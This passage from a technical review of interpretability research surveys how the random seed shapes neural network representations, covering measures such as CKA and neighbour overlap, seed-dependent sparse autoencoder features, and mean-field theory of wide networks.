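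*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) was an early comparison of image networks trained from different initialisations. Some units had close counterparts in the other networks, and others had none. Even when no single unit had a partner, groups of units often spanned similar subspaces, so weighted sums of one group could reproduce the other.

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) defines group matching exactly. A set of units in one network matches a set in the other if weighted sums of each set reproduce every unit in the other set, up to a relative error ε. To find the largest match, the paper's algorithm starts with all the units in a layer of both networks and repeatedly removes any unit that the other network's remaining units can't reproduce to within ε. The similarity score is the proportion of units left when no more can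 be removed.

They trained five networks of each type from different seeds on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. In most convolutional layers the similarity score was very low, and in deep networks it was almost zero. It was higher near the input, where features are simpler, and sometimes near the output in accurate networks. The similarity near the output is partly unavoidable, because two accurate classifiers must produce similar outputs for each class.

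Matches rarely involved only a few units. In one layer close to the output, with ε set to 0.152, the algorithm kept 118 units of one network, but the smallest sets that matched on their own contained more than 80 units. Li and colleagues also found that single units often lack partners, but this result gives much less support for shared subspaces.

The strictness of the definition explains part of the disagreement. With ε = 0.3, the other network must account for at least 91 per cent of a unit's squared activation. A unit that falls short is removed from the match, which may cause other units to fall short too. Wang and colleagues asked whether the networks had learned different representations or whether subspace matching was a poor measure.

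Unit matching can also understate the similarity between networks that use superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows how this lowers matching scores. If one network has a unit for a single feature and the other has a unit that mixes that feature equally with two more, the correlation between the two units is at most 1/√3, or about 0.58.

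The effect also occurs when both networks mix features. Suppose the units of one network combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while those of the other combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. Each unit shares one of its two features with its best match in the other network, so the correlations are only 0.5, although the two layers represent the same features apart from those at the ends of the list.

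Longon and colleagues checked that different seeds can lead to such arrangements. They trained pairs of small networks to compress 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 units. The two 32-unit networks in a pair both represented nearly all the features but arranged them differently across their units. Almost every unit had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other network. They could not check the arrangement in full-sized networks, where nobody knows the true features, so they used sparse autoencoders as an indirect test.

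### Comparing whole layers with CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compares layers without pairing their units. Let X be a table with one row per input and one column per unit of the first network's layer, and let Y be the same for the second network. After subtracting each column's average,

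CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Each layer defines a kernel, the inner product of its activations on two inputs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine between two layers' centred kernel matrices, so two layers with a CKA of 1 have the same kernel apart from scale and centring. Since the kernel determines the solution of ridge regression, fitting a new ℓ2-penalised output layer on either layer gives nearly the same predictions.

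CKA does not change when someone reorders or rotates the units, or multiplies the whole layer by one number. It does change when different features grow by different amounts. Take the four inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a layer with the two features x₁ and x₂. A second layer contains the same features rotated by 45 degrees, and a third contains x₁ and 3x₂:

| Comparison with the first layer | Average correlation of matched units | CKA |
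|---|---|---|
| Features rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 1 |
| Second feature multiplied by 3 | 1 | 0.78 |

An output layer could undo either change, so all three layers can support the same predictions. How the two changes rank depends on which invariance the measure has.

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten image classifiers with the same architecture and different initialisations. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another. CKA identified the corresponding layer more than 99 per cent of the time, whereas several older measures rarely did. Independent runs thus organise their layers in recognisably similar ways. The test does not show that the layers contain the same features, because the corresponding layer only has to be more similar than the other layers.

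### Weight decay and the shape of a representation

The stretched features in the example also show what weight decay does to a representation. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input with one weight matrix and reconstructs it with another. Without a weight penalty, any invertible change to the compressed representation leaves the loss unchanged if the second matrix compensates, as in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues.

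The starting weights then determine how much training stretches each feature. In the earlier two-weight model, gradient descent with very small steps keeps u² − v² constant while it fits the product uv. If the best product is 1, a run that starts with u = v reaches u = v = 1, while another run can end at v = 3 and u = ⅓. Both runs compute the same function, but the feature vx is three times as large in the second. Shi and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, two independent runs of the linear autoencoder almost surely have a CKA below 1, and more training data does not raise it to 1.

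Weight decay favours |u| = |v|, which fixes the size of each feature. In the autoencoder, all global minima of the penalised loss on a given sample have the same inner products between representations, so they share one kernel and the CKA between any two of them is 1. Their weights can still differ by a rotation.

The result is about global minima of a linear model, where all runs learn the same subspace and differ only in how they stretch it. Shi and colleagues confirmed the main predictions for this model, but several of them failed in trained networks that did not satisfy the theorem's conditions.

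### The case for convergence and its critics

Networks that differ in more than their seeds may also learn similar representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that increasingly capable networks converge on one representation of the world, even when their architectures, training objectives and types of data differ. As part of their evidence, they compared image models' representations of pictures with language models' representations of the captions, and found that the overlap was greater for more capable language models. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list representations shared across models among the signs that such a theory is emerging.

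Huh and colleagues compared pairs of models by the overlap of their nearest neighbours. For each input, they found the k inputs with the most similar representations in each model, then counted how many inputs appeared in both sets. With k = 10 and five shared neighbours on average, the overlap is 0.5. The overlap depends only on the order of the distances from each input, so stretching the distances without changing their order has no effect.

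Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that the choice of measure matters because some scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. For two unrelated layers, the average neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared and n is the number of inputs. This is about 0.01 for k = 10 and the 1,024 image–caption pairs in the original experiment. The average for CKA rises with the number of dimensions in which the activations vary. It is about 0.1 (100/1,023) if both layers effectively use 100 dimensions and about 0.39 if they use 400.

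Deeper models add a further bias. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 12-layer and a 24-layer model give 288 pairs, and doubling both depths gives 1,152. Even when the scores reflect only chance, the highest tends to increase with the number of pairs.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model many times, so that its activations no longer corresponded to those of the other, and recomputed the best score after each shuffle. They took a high percentile τ of these chance scores as the new zero, so that a score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if it is below τ. In 204 pairings of image and language models, this correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

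They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the distances between them. The correction weakens the evidence for global convergence but does not rule it out, because a correlation of 0.45 is still a trend.

Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the correction can remove or reverse a trend. For example, if the best CKA rises from 0.30 for a small model to 0.40 for a large one, while the chance threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.30, the corrected score falls from 0.22 to 0.14. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best pair, using Huh and colleagues' preprocessing, the trend kept its direction after correction. They consider the question of global convergence still open.

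They also explained how neighbour overlap and CKA can disagree without either being wrong. If two models put the distances between inputs in the same order but give them different relative sizes, they share every neighbour but can have a CKA below 1. In a simplified model of contrastive learning, which trains a network to give matching inputs similar representations, two common training objectives produce such a pair of models. One preserves a squared distance D, and the other turns it into 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is a constant. With t = ½, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 become 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96, which keeps their order but squeezes the larger ones together.

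Neighbour overlap measures agreement at a scale that depends on both k and the sample size. Ten neighbours are the closest 1 per cent of about 1,000 inputs but the closest 0.001 per cent of a million, so the same k measures much finer agreement in a larger sample. Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that the overlap between image and language models falls sharply on large test sets unless k grows in proportion to the size of the set. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to the finer scale.

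Most of this evidence compares different kinds of model. Networks that differ only in their seed have the same architecture, data and objective, so they should be at least as similar to each other. High neighbour overlap between two such networks means that inputs have similar neighbours in both, but the networks can still differ in their features, their units and the distances between inputs.

### Networks that agree before training

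Two networks with the same architecture can have very similar representations before any training. In *To Align or Not To Align* (October 2026), Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić measured the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours between randomly initialised copies of the same image model. It averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.72 to 0.89 across model families. The overlap between untrained image models from different families was about 0.54.

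The architecture explains why untrained copies agree, because the kernel of a wide random layer hardly depends on the seed, as in random-feature models. In language models, the overlap between untrained copies was lower and varied more, from 0.4 to 0.8.

Two untrained copies of a network have strongly related representations because both depend on the same inputs through the same architecture. Shuffling the inputs does not correct for this similarity, since it only tests whether two representations are related at all. Subtracting a chance level of 0.01, for example, barely changes an overlap of 0.83. A study of different seeds therefore needs an untrained pair as a second baseline, to separate the similarity due to training from the similarity due to the architecture.

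The same experiments show that training replaces most of the initial structure. On average, a trained image model shared only 19% of its neighbours with an untrained one, so high agreement between two trained networks does not come only from their initial state.

Architectures that start with similar neighbourhoods tend to finish with similar ones. The neighbourhood overlap between two model families before training correlated with their overlap after training, at 0.69 across 21 pairs of image-model families and 0.91 across 42 pairs of language-model families. These correlations come from comparing different families, so they do not isolate the effect of a seed.

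### Noise and the amount of data

How alike two networks become also depends on their training data. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained identical networks on different samples from the same source. For each input, they found its nearest neighbour in one network and that neighbour's rank in the other. If the ranks are mostly low, the networks are aligned.

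For a two-layer linear network with small initial weights, they derived a formula for the correlation between the representations. Let S be the strength of the signal relative to the noise, and let r be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. When r is above 1, the correlation is

S / (S + 1/(r − 1)).

With S = 5, the correlation is 0.98 for r = 11, 0.83 for r = 2 and 0.33 for r = 1.1. It falls to zero at r = 1, where the model has just enough weights to fit the examples exactly and noise distorts the model most. With fewer examples, the networks partly agree again. A second formula gives a correlation of 0.36 for r = ½.

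ReLU networks and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern. Agreement was lower when more of the labels were random, and it reached a minimum near the point where the network can just fit its data. Better test results did not always come with better alignment. When the linear networks had plenty of data, they reached the same error at different noise levels, but those trained with less noise were more alike.

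These runs differed in their training data, and the CIFAR-10 pairs started from the same initial weights, so the experiments do not measure the effect of a seed. They do suggest that a similarity score measured at one data set size may not hold at another. If label noise makes a network's features less determinate, changing the seed could plausibly have a larger effect near the same point.

### Disagreement between predictions

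The most direct measure of how differently two networks behave is the proportion of inputs they label differently. It uses only the predicted labels, so when two networks agree on a label, it doesn't capture differences in their confidence or in how they reached that label.

Accuracy limits how much two networks can disagree, so a raw percentage can mislead. If two classifiers with accuracy a make independent mistakes on a problem with C classes, they disagree on a proportion

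2a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²(C − 2)/(C − 1)

of the inputs. For 90 per cent accuracy and ten classes this is 18.9 per cent. The ResNets of Summers and Dinneen, which had about that accuracy, disagreed on 10.7 per cent of the images, a little over half as much as independent mistakes would produce. Networks from different seeds therefore make many of the same mistakes, presumably because some images are hard for all of them.

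Fort and colleagues divided disagreement by the error rate to compare networks of unequal accuracy. At a given accuracy, networks from different initialisations disagreed more than variants sampled around a single trained network, for instance by switching off random units or adding noise to the weights. Moving far through weight space was not enough on its own to produce different predictions.

The measured difference also depends on the inputs. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were given photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, the spread of the predicted probabilities was 0.384 between independent runs and 0.153 between checkpoints of one run. Two networks that rarely disagree on ordinary test images may therefore disagree much more on unfamiliar ones.

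Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, compared accuracy, predictions and CKA in the same pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair started from identical weights, so the difference between them came from their training history. One learned to recognise the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits, in the same order.

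In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks came within 0.2 percentage points of each other in accuracy while both were at least 97 per cent accurate. The networks in these pairs still labelled about 3 per cent of the images differently, and their CKA, averaged over two layers, was about 0.86. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the gap remained after 50,000 further steps of identical training, when the average CKA was 0.81.

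Mutlu froze the networks and trained a new output layer on each. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the two networks in each pair gave almost equally accurate classifiers despite the difference in CKA. The networks had kept much the same information about the digits but arranged it differently.

### Language models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds on 100 million tokens of text and computed the correlations between all pairs of neurons. Only 1 to 5 per cent of the neurons were universal, meaning that neurons with closely matching activations appeared in the other models, even though language models have far more units among which to find a match.

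Most of the models' neurons are thus specific to a seed, but the models may still share features. If they spread the same features over their neurons in different ways, the correlations between neurons would be low, as in the toy networks of Longon and colleagues. The small percentage is therefore only weak evidence that the models' features differ.

The seed seems to matter less for behaviour. For the PolyPythias collection, van der Wal and colleagues trained five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each. Each seed changed both the initial weights and the data order. They found highly consistent training dynamics across seeds and sizes, apart from a few outlying runs. This result is compatible with the gains from averaging several language models, because average performance can be stable while individual answers vary.

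Another approach compares the procedures models use. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, made variants of a model by altering parts that play no role in a given task. They checked whether the model's internal activations resembled those of its own variants more than those of a second model. The score was 1 if the two models were indistinguishable by their activations and 0 if they were always distinguishable.

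For hand-built networks with known procedures, the score was high when the procedures were the same and low when they differed. On the task of working out who receives an object in a sentence, the average score between models of different sizes was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but 0.13 between the two families. These scores show that models can solve the same task in ways that a comparison of activations can distinguish. They don't show whether two seeds lead to the same procedure, because the models also differ in size, training data and architecture.

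### Which differences each measure registers

The table shows the measures for five kinds of difference. In the first three columns, the next layer compensates for the change, so the predictions stay the same. There is no barrier in the last column because the usual losses are convex in the output layer's weights.

| Measure | Units reordered | Layer rotated | Features stretched unequally | Different features learned | Only the output layer differs |
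|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the weights | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Loss barrier | usually | usually | usually | usually | no |
| Loss barrier after reordering | no | usually | usually | usually | no |
| Correlation of matched units | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Subspace match | no | no | no | yes | no |
| CKA | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Neighbour overlap | no | no | sometimes | usually | no |
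| Share of predictions that differ | no | no | no | on some inputs | yes |

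## Seed dependence in sparse autoencoders

Single units of a language model are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the model's activations. The SAE rebuilds each activation vector from a few directions in a long learned list, and researchers interpret each direction as a feature. The language model stays fixed, so if two SAEs trained on the same activations find different features, the difference comes from the SAEs' training.

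### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Let h be the vector of activations in one layer for one token of text. The SAE turns h into a code z and then turns the code into a reconstruction ĥ:

z = max(0, Eh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c.

Each entry of z belongs to one unit of the SAE, called a latent. A row of the encoder matrix E determines when the latent is active, and a column of the decoder matrix D, usually kept at length 1, is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. The columns of D together form the dictionary, which usually has several times as many directions as h has entries. Training minimises the average of

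‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + …),

where the second term is an ℓ1 penalty that pushes most of the code to zero. A common variant, the TopK autoencoder, has no penalty. It keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero.

Many researchers hoped that this procedure would find a single, correct list of a model's features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, quote Elhage and colleagues' 2022 aim to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model". With such a list, researchers might be able to check safety properties such as "a model will never lie". The hope is justified only if a unique list exists and an SAE can find it.

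### Coding is convex, but learning the dictionary is not

If the dictionary D is fixed, finding the best code z for one activation is a lasso problem with non-negative weights. This problem is convex, and its solution is unique unless the dictionary's directions are specially related. Training the dictionary as well makes the problem non-convex because the reconstruction depends on products of D and z, which is the same reason that training a two-layer network is non-convex.

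An SAE's encoder has to produce each code in a single pass, so it does not solve even the convex part exactly. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with known features, then kept the dictionaries and optimised each code separately. In one ReLU autoencoder with about 3,000 latents, the correlation between the recovered and true codes rose from 0.83 to 0.98.

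Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the non-convex loss, but a non-convex loss can still have only one solution up to trivial changes, as in the linear networks discussed earlier. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem that guarantees this kind of uniqueness for dictionaries in which no two different codes, each with at most k active latents, produce the same vector. If two such dictionaries both reproduce a sufficiently varied data set exactly, using at most k latents per example, they are identical apart from the order and scale of their directions.

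Real SAEs do not reconstruct activations exactly, and the theorem's data set would contain about 10³⁶³ examples for 16,384 latents with 64 active at a time. The condition on codes can also fail. For example, if three directions of length 1 lie in one plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the middle one is the sum of the other two, so one latent or two can produce the same vector. An ℓ1 penalty favours the single latent, because its code adds up to 1 instead of 2. A TopK autoencoder that can activate both latents has no such penalty, and it reconstructs the vector equally well without the middle direction in its dictionary. This may partly explain why TopK autoencoders often depend more on the seed.

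### Two runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so the autoencoders differed only in their initial weights.

To compare the autoencoders, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to find the best one-to-one pairing of their latents, as in unit matching. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. This threshold is demanding, because the best match among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.15.

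By this rule the two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their latents. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the figure was 30 per cent. Larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. ReLU autoencoders with an ℓ1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders. About 35 per cent of the latents in one autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42 per cent chance of reappearing in each run, only about 1 per cent would have no counterpart. Latents therefore differ greatly in how reproducible they are.

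Latents without a counterpart can still be interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description scored highly for accuracy on an automatic test. The latent paired with it in the second autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10. A single training run can therefore miss interpretable features that appear in another.

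### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64, changing only the initial weights. To estimate how often a latent reappears, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with that latent's was at least 0.7. The average reappearance rate was about 75 per cent.

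Most latents were near one end of the scale or the other. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. They compared several types of autoencoder on the same layer:

| Type of autoencoder | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
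| ReLU with ℓ1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ℓ1 autoencoder is by far the most stable but reconstructs the activations less well. With longer training, the share of unstable features in the TopK autoencoders fell at first but levelled off at about 8 per cent, even with 10 billion training tokens.

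Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking on Pythia 160M, where TopK autoencoders agreed more across seeds than ℓ1 ones. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, report a suggestion that dead latents, which never activate, explain part of the conflict. A dead latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction error and can stay near its random starting direction, so autoencoders with many dead latents look unstable if the comparison includes them.

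The effect of dictionary size also varies. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, increasing the number of latents from 16,384 to 65,536 lowered the unstable share from 22 to 9 per cent in an early layer of GPT-2 but raised it from 6 to 47 per cent in a middle layer of Pythia.

### Why the headline figures are not comparable

The 75 per cent figure is also an average over pairs of autoencoders, so averaging does not explain why it is higher than 42 or 30 per cent. The autoencoders differ in size, training data, model and layer, and the matching rules differ too. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions and allowed several latents to share a partner, though a one-to-one pairing gave nearly the same set of matched latents. Leaving out the encoder can make a much bigger difference.

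Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied a loose and a strict matching rule to the same autoencoders. In one experiment on handwritten digits, 48 per cent of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7 per cent met the strict rule, which is similar to Paulo and Belrose's.

Two latents with similar decoder directions can have different effects, because they can add the same direction on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image models. Li removed one latent's contribution from a layer, separately removed the contribution of its match from another seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. Li counted the removals as equivalent if the squared difference between the two changes was at most 25 per cent of the squared size of the first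 change. Between 12 and 70 per cent of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches.

The same comparison at the layer itself has a simple formula. Let c be the cosine between the two directions, ρ the cosine between the two latents' activations across all tokens, and r the ratio of their sizes. The relative error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

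For given c and ρ, the error is smallest at r = cρ, where it equals 1 − (cρ)². Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 have an error of at least 0.51, even if they are active on exactly the same tokens. An error of 0.25 or less requires cρ to be at least 0.87. Many pairs that count as shared at the usual threshold are therefore far from interchangeable.

### Unstable latents and stable subspaces

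Individual unstable latents matter little. In GPT-2 they were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. To compensate for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions much more. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents often mentioned surface patterns, such as words starting with "Tro", while those of stable latents more often mentioned phrases and grammatical roles.

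The unstable latents' directions were concentrated in a smaller part of the activation space than the stable latents' directions, and that part was similar across seeds. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents also accounted for much of the variation among another run's. Different seeds therefore produced unstable latents that lay in largely the same subspace but had different individual directions.

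Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data. They built 80 features that pointed in unrelated directions in a 32-dimensional space and 20 that lay in one plane, and summed eight features to make each example. Autoencoders from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although together they recovered a similar plane. As with the three directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so different codes can produce the same vector and the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply.

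### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to anchor the dictionary to the data. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of actual activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The resulting dictionaries differed less between runs, but Brzozowski and Chung showed that this agreement came mainly from starting every run with the same dictionary, made from the centres of clusters in the data. When they gave each run its own random start, the anchored dictionaries converged more slowly than ordinary ones. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a latent to its nearest counterpart in another run (one minus the cosine) was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK autoencoders.

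Anchoring also made the reconstruction worse, lowering the explained variance on Pythia 160M from 93.7 to 75.8 per cent. Ordinary autoencoders that shared the clustered starting dictionary agreed more closely with one another than the anchored ones did, and explained 91.4 per cent of the variance. But runs that start from the same dictionary may agree only because they never moved far from it, so their agreement is weak evidence that the data determine the features. These experiments covered one layer of one language model and images of one class, with a single set of training settings.

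With an ℓ2 penalty on their weights, autoencoders trained from different seeds share more features but still do not reach one solution as kernel methods do. Jedryszek and Crook found that the penalty raised the proportion of strictly shared live latents in TopK autoencoders on a small Pythia model from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. It also eliminated most of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 latents live in one case. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary and that an unpenalised autoencoder of that size might learn similar features.

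Another option is to pool latents from several autoencoders. Gerasimov and colleagues did this, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often and trained the result briefly. The new autoencoder had few unstable latents and explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. However, this method requires training several autoencoders to obtain one, and the brief training at the end made some of the selected latents less reproducible.

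Choi and colleagues instead replaced the encoder with the convex coding problem. Their method solves this problem for each activation, refits the sizes of the active entries without the penalty, and then updates the dictionary. It also penalises latents that are active together and point in similar directions. Across four image and language models, the average cosine between matched directions from different seeds was 0.84, about 18 per cent higher than the average of six existing methods. The best existing method scored only 2 per cent lower on this measure, but 13 per cent lower on agreement between codes. Solving the coding problem for every input slows training, and they tested only fairly small models.

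### One useful description or one true structure

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activations, not a universal list of features. Song and colleagues reply that high consistency is attainable. Their best TopK autoencoders on Pythia 160M had an average cosine of 0.80 between matched directions from different seeds, which does not mean that 80 per cent of the features were shared. Agreement rose with how often a latent was active, from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent.

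Reproducibility provides information that a plausible description does not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the automatic descriptions could still score highly, but few latents were stable across seeds. Stability still doesn't prove that a feature is real. In Song and colleagues' artificial data, an autoencoder with twice as many latents as true features matched the truth well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but two such autoencoders agreed with each other at only 0.77 because each had picked a different set of good approximations.

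Gerasimov and colleagues' results support an intermediate reading, in which seeds find the same structure but describe parts of it with different directions. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable latent. In their artificial data, the 20 features in the plane were real, and the autoencoders failed to identify them. Nobody knows whether a language model uses particular directions inside its reproducible subspaces. If it does, a better method might find them. If it uses only the subspace, seeds that find different directions spanning it describe it equally well.

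*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends treating SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition and reporting how stable they are across seeds.

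## When width removes the effect of the seed

An infinitely wide network in the lazy regime has the same kernel for every seed, but it learns no features. With a smaller output scale, a very wide network learns features, and the seed can still have almost no effect. The argument for this relies on viewing the network as a population of hidden units instead of a list of weights.

### A network as a population of units

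Take a network with one hidden layer whose output is the average of the outputs of its m units:

f(x) = (h(w₁, x) + … + h(wₘ, x))/m.

Unit j has weights wⱼ = (aⱼ, bⱼ), where bⱼ is the vector of incoming weights and aⱼ is the outgoing weight, and its output is h(wⱼ, x) = aⱼσ(bⱼ·x). The network's output f(x) is the average of these outputs over all units. Reordering the units does not change the average, so f depends only on which weights occur and in what proportions. The distribution μ records these proportions, and f(x) is the average of h(w, x) over weights w drawn from μ. In an infinitely wide network, μ can be any probability distribution. Researchers call this the mean-field description because each unit interacts with the others only through their average.

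The network's output is linear in μ, the distribution of its units' weights, so a network that takes half its units from each of two others computes the average of their functions. If the loss is convex in the output, the combined network's loss is at most the average of theirs. The loss is therefore convex in μ, although it is not convex in the individual weights. In the two-weight model a·b·x, averaging the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) gives (0, 0), which computes zero, but a network with half its units at each solution still computes x.

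### Why entropy gives one optimal population

A convex objective can still have more than one minimiser. In the example with the training point x = (1, 1) and y = 2, suppose that a proportion p of the hidden units compute 2x₁ and the rest compute 2x₂. The output at the training point is 2 for every p, but at the new input (1, 0) it is 2p, which can be anything from 0 to 2.

Weight decay does not break this tie. For a population μ of units, the ℓ2 penalty is λ times the average of ‖w‖² over μ. The penalty is strictly convex in the weights but only linear in μ, so if two populations have the same penalty, every mixture of them has it too.

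An entropy term, τ∫μ(w) log μ(w) dw with τ > 0, does break the tie. It is high when the units are concentrated in a few settings and low when they are spread out, and it is strictly convex in μ. With two kinds of unit, the integral becomes p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is 0 when all units are of one kind and reaches its minimum, −0.693, at p = ½. The best network then uses both features equally and predicts 1 at (1, 0).

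The full objective is the loss plus the ℓ2 penalty plus the entropy term. It has at most one minimiser because, as in the kernel proof, an equal mixture of two different minimising distributions would have a lower value. The ℓ2 penalty is still necessary, because without it the entropy term could keep falling as the units spread further apart, and no minimum would exist.

*Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) proves that a unique minimiser exists for any loss that is smooth, convex in μ and bounded from below. *A Mean-Field Theory of Lazy Training in Two-Layer Neural Nets* (Tzen and Raginsky, 2020) proves a similar theorem for squared error and bounded units. It combines the entropy term and the ℓ2 penalty into one term that measures how far μ is from a Gaussian. If this term has a large enough weight, the optimal units hardly differ from random Gaussian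 ones, so a unique solution can involve very little feature learning.

### Noisy gradient descent

Ordinary gradient descent does not minimise the entropy term, but gradient descent with added noise does. At each step of size η, every unit moves along its own gradient and receives a random push:

wⱼ ← wⱼ − ηgⱼ + √(2τη)·ξⱼ.

The vector gⱼ is the gradient of the loss and the ℓ2 penalty for unit j, multiplied by m because each unit supplies only 1/m of the output, and ξⱼ is a standard Gaussian vector. The gradients move the units towards useful weights, while the noise spreads them out. At the optimum these two effects balance, and the density of units with weights w is proportional to exp(−Ψ(w)/τ), where Ψ(w) is the rate at which the loss and the penalty would rise as units with weights w were added. With τ = 0.1, weights whose Ψ is lower by 0.23 are ten times as common.

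*Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics and Energy Landscape of Neural Networks* proves that an infinitely wide network trained in this way, with very small steps, converges to the optimal distribution from almost any initialisation, including random Gaussian weights. The proof assumes a smooth convex loss, bounded data, a smooth and bounded activation, and outgoing weights that pass through a bounded function. ReLU does not meet these conditions, although later work covers some unbounded activations.

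Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, proved that the gap to the optimum shrinks exponentially for any positive τ, whereas most earlier proofs of such a rate needed strong regularisation. With an ℓ2 penalty, the guaranteed rate is proportional to λe^(−c/τ), where c depends on the network and the data. If e^(−c/τ) is e⁻⁵, halving τ makes it e⁻¹⁰, so the guaranteed time becomes about 150 times longer. A unit in a shallow local minimum escapes only when noise happens to push it over the barrier, which is extremely rare when the noise is weak. So in practice, a network with little noise can stay near the solution its starting weights led to.

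### The error with a finite number of units

For a smooth loss, the best network with m units has a loss within 2L/m of the best possible distribution's, where L is a constant that depends on how sharply the loss responds to changes in μ. This bound shows only that such weights exist, not that training finds them. During training, the units influence one another because each unit's gradient depends on an error they all share. As m grows, this shared error becomes predictable and the units become nearly independent, which probabilists call propagation of chaos.

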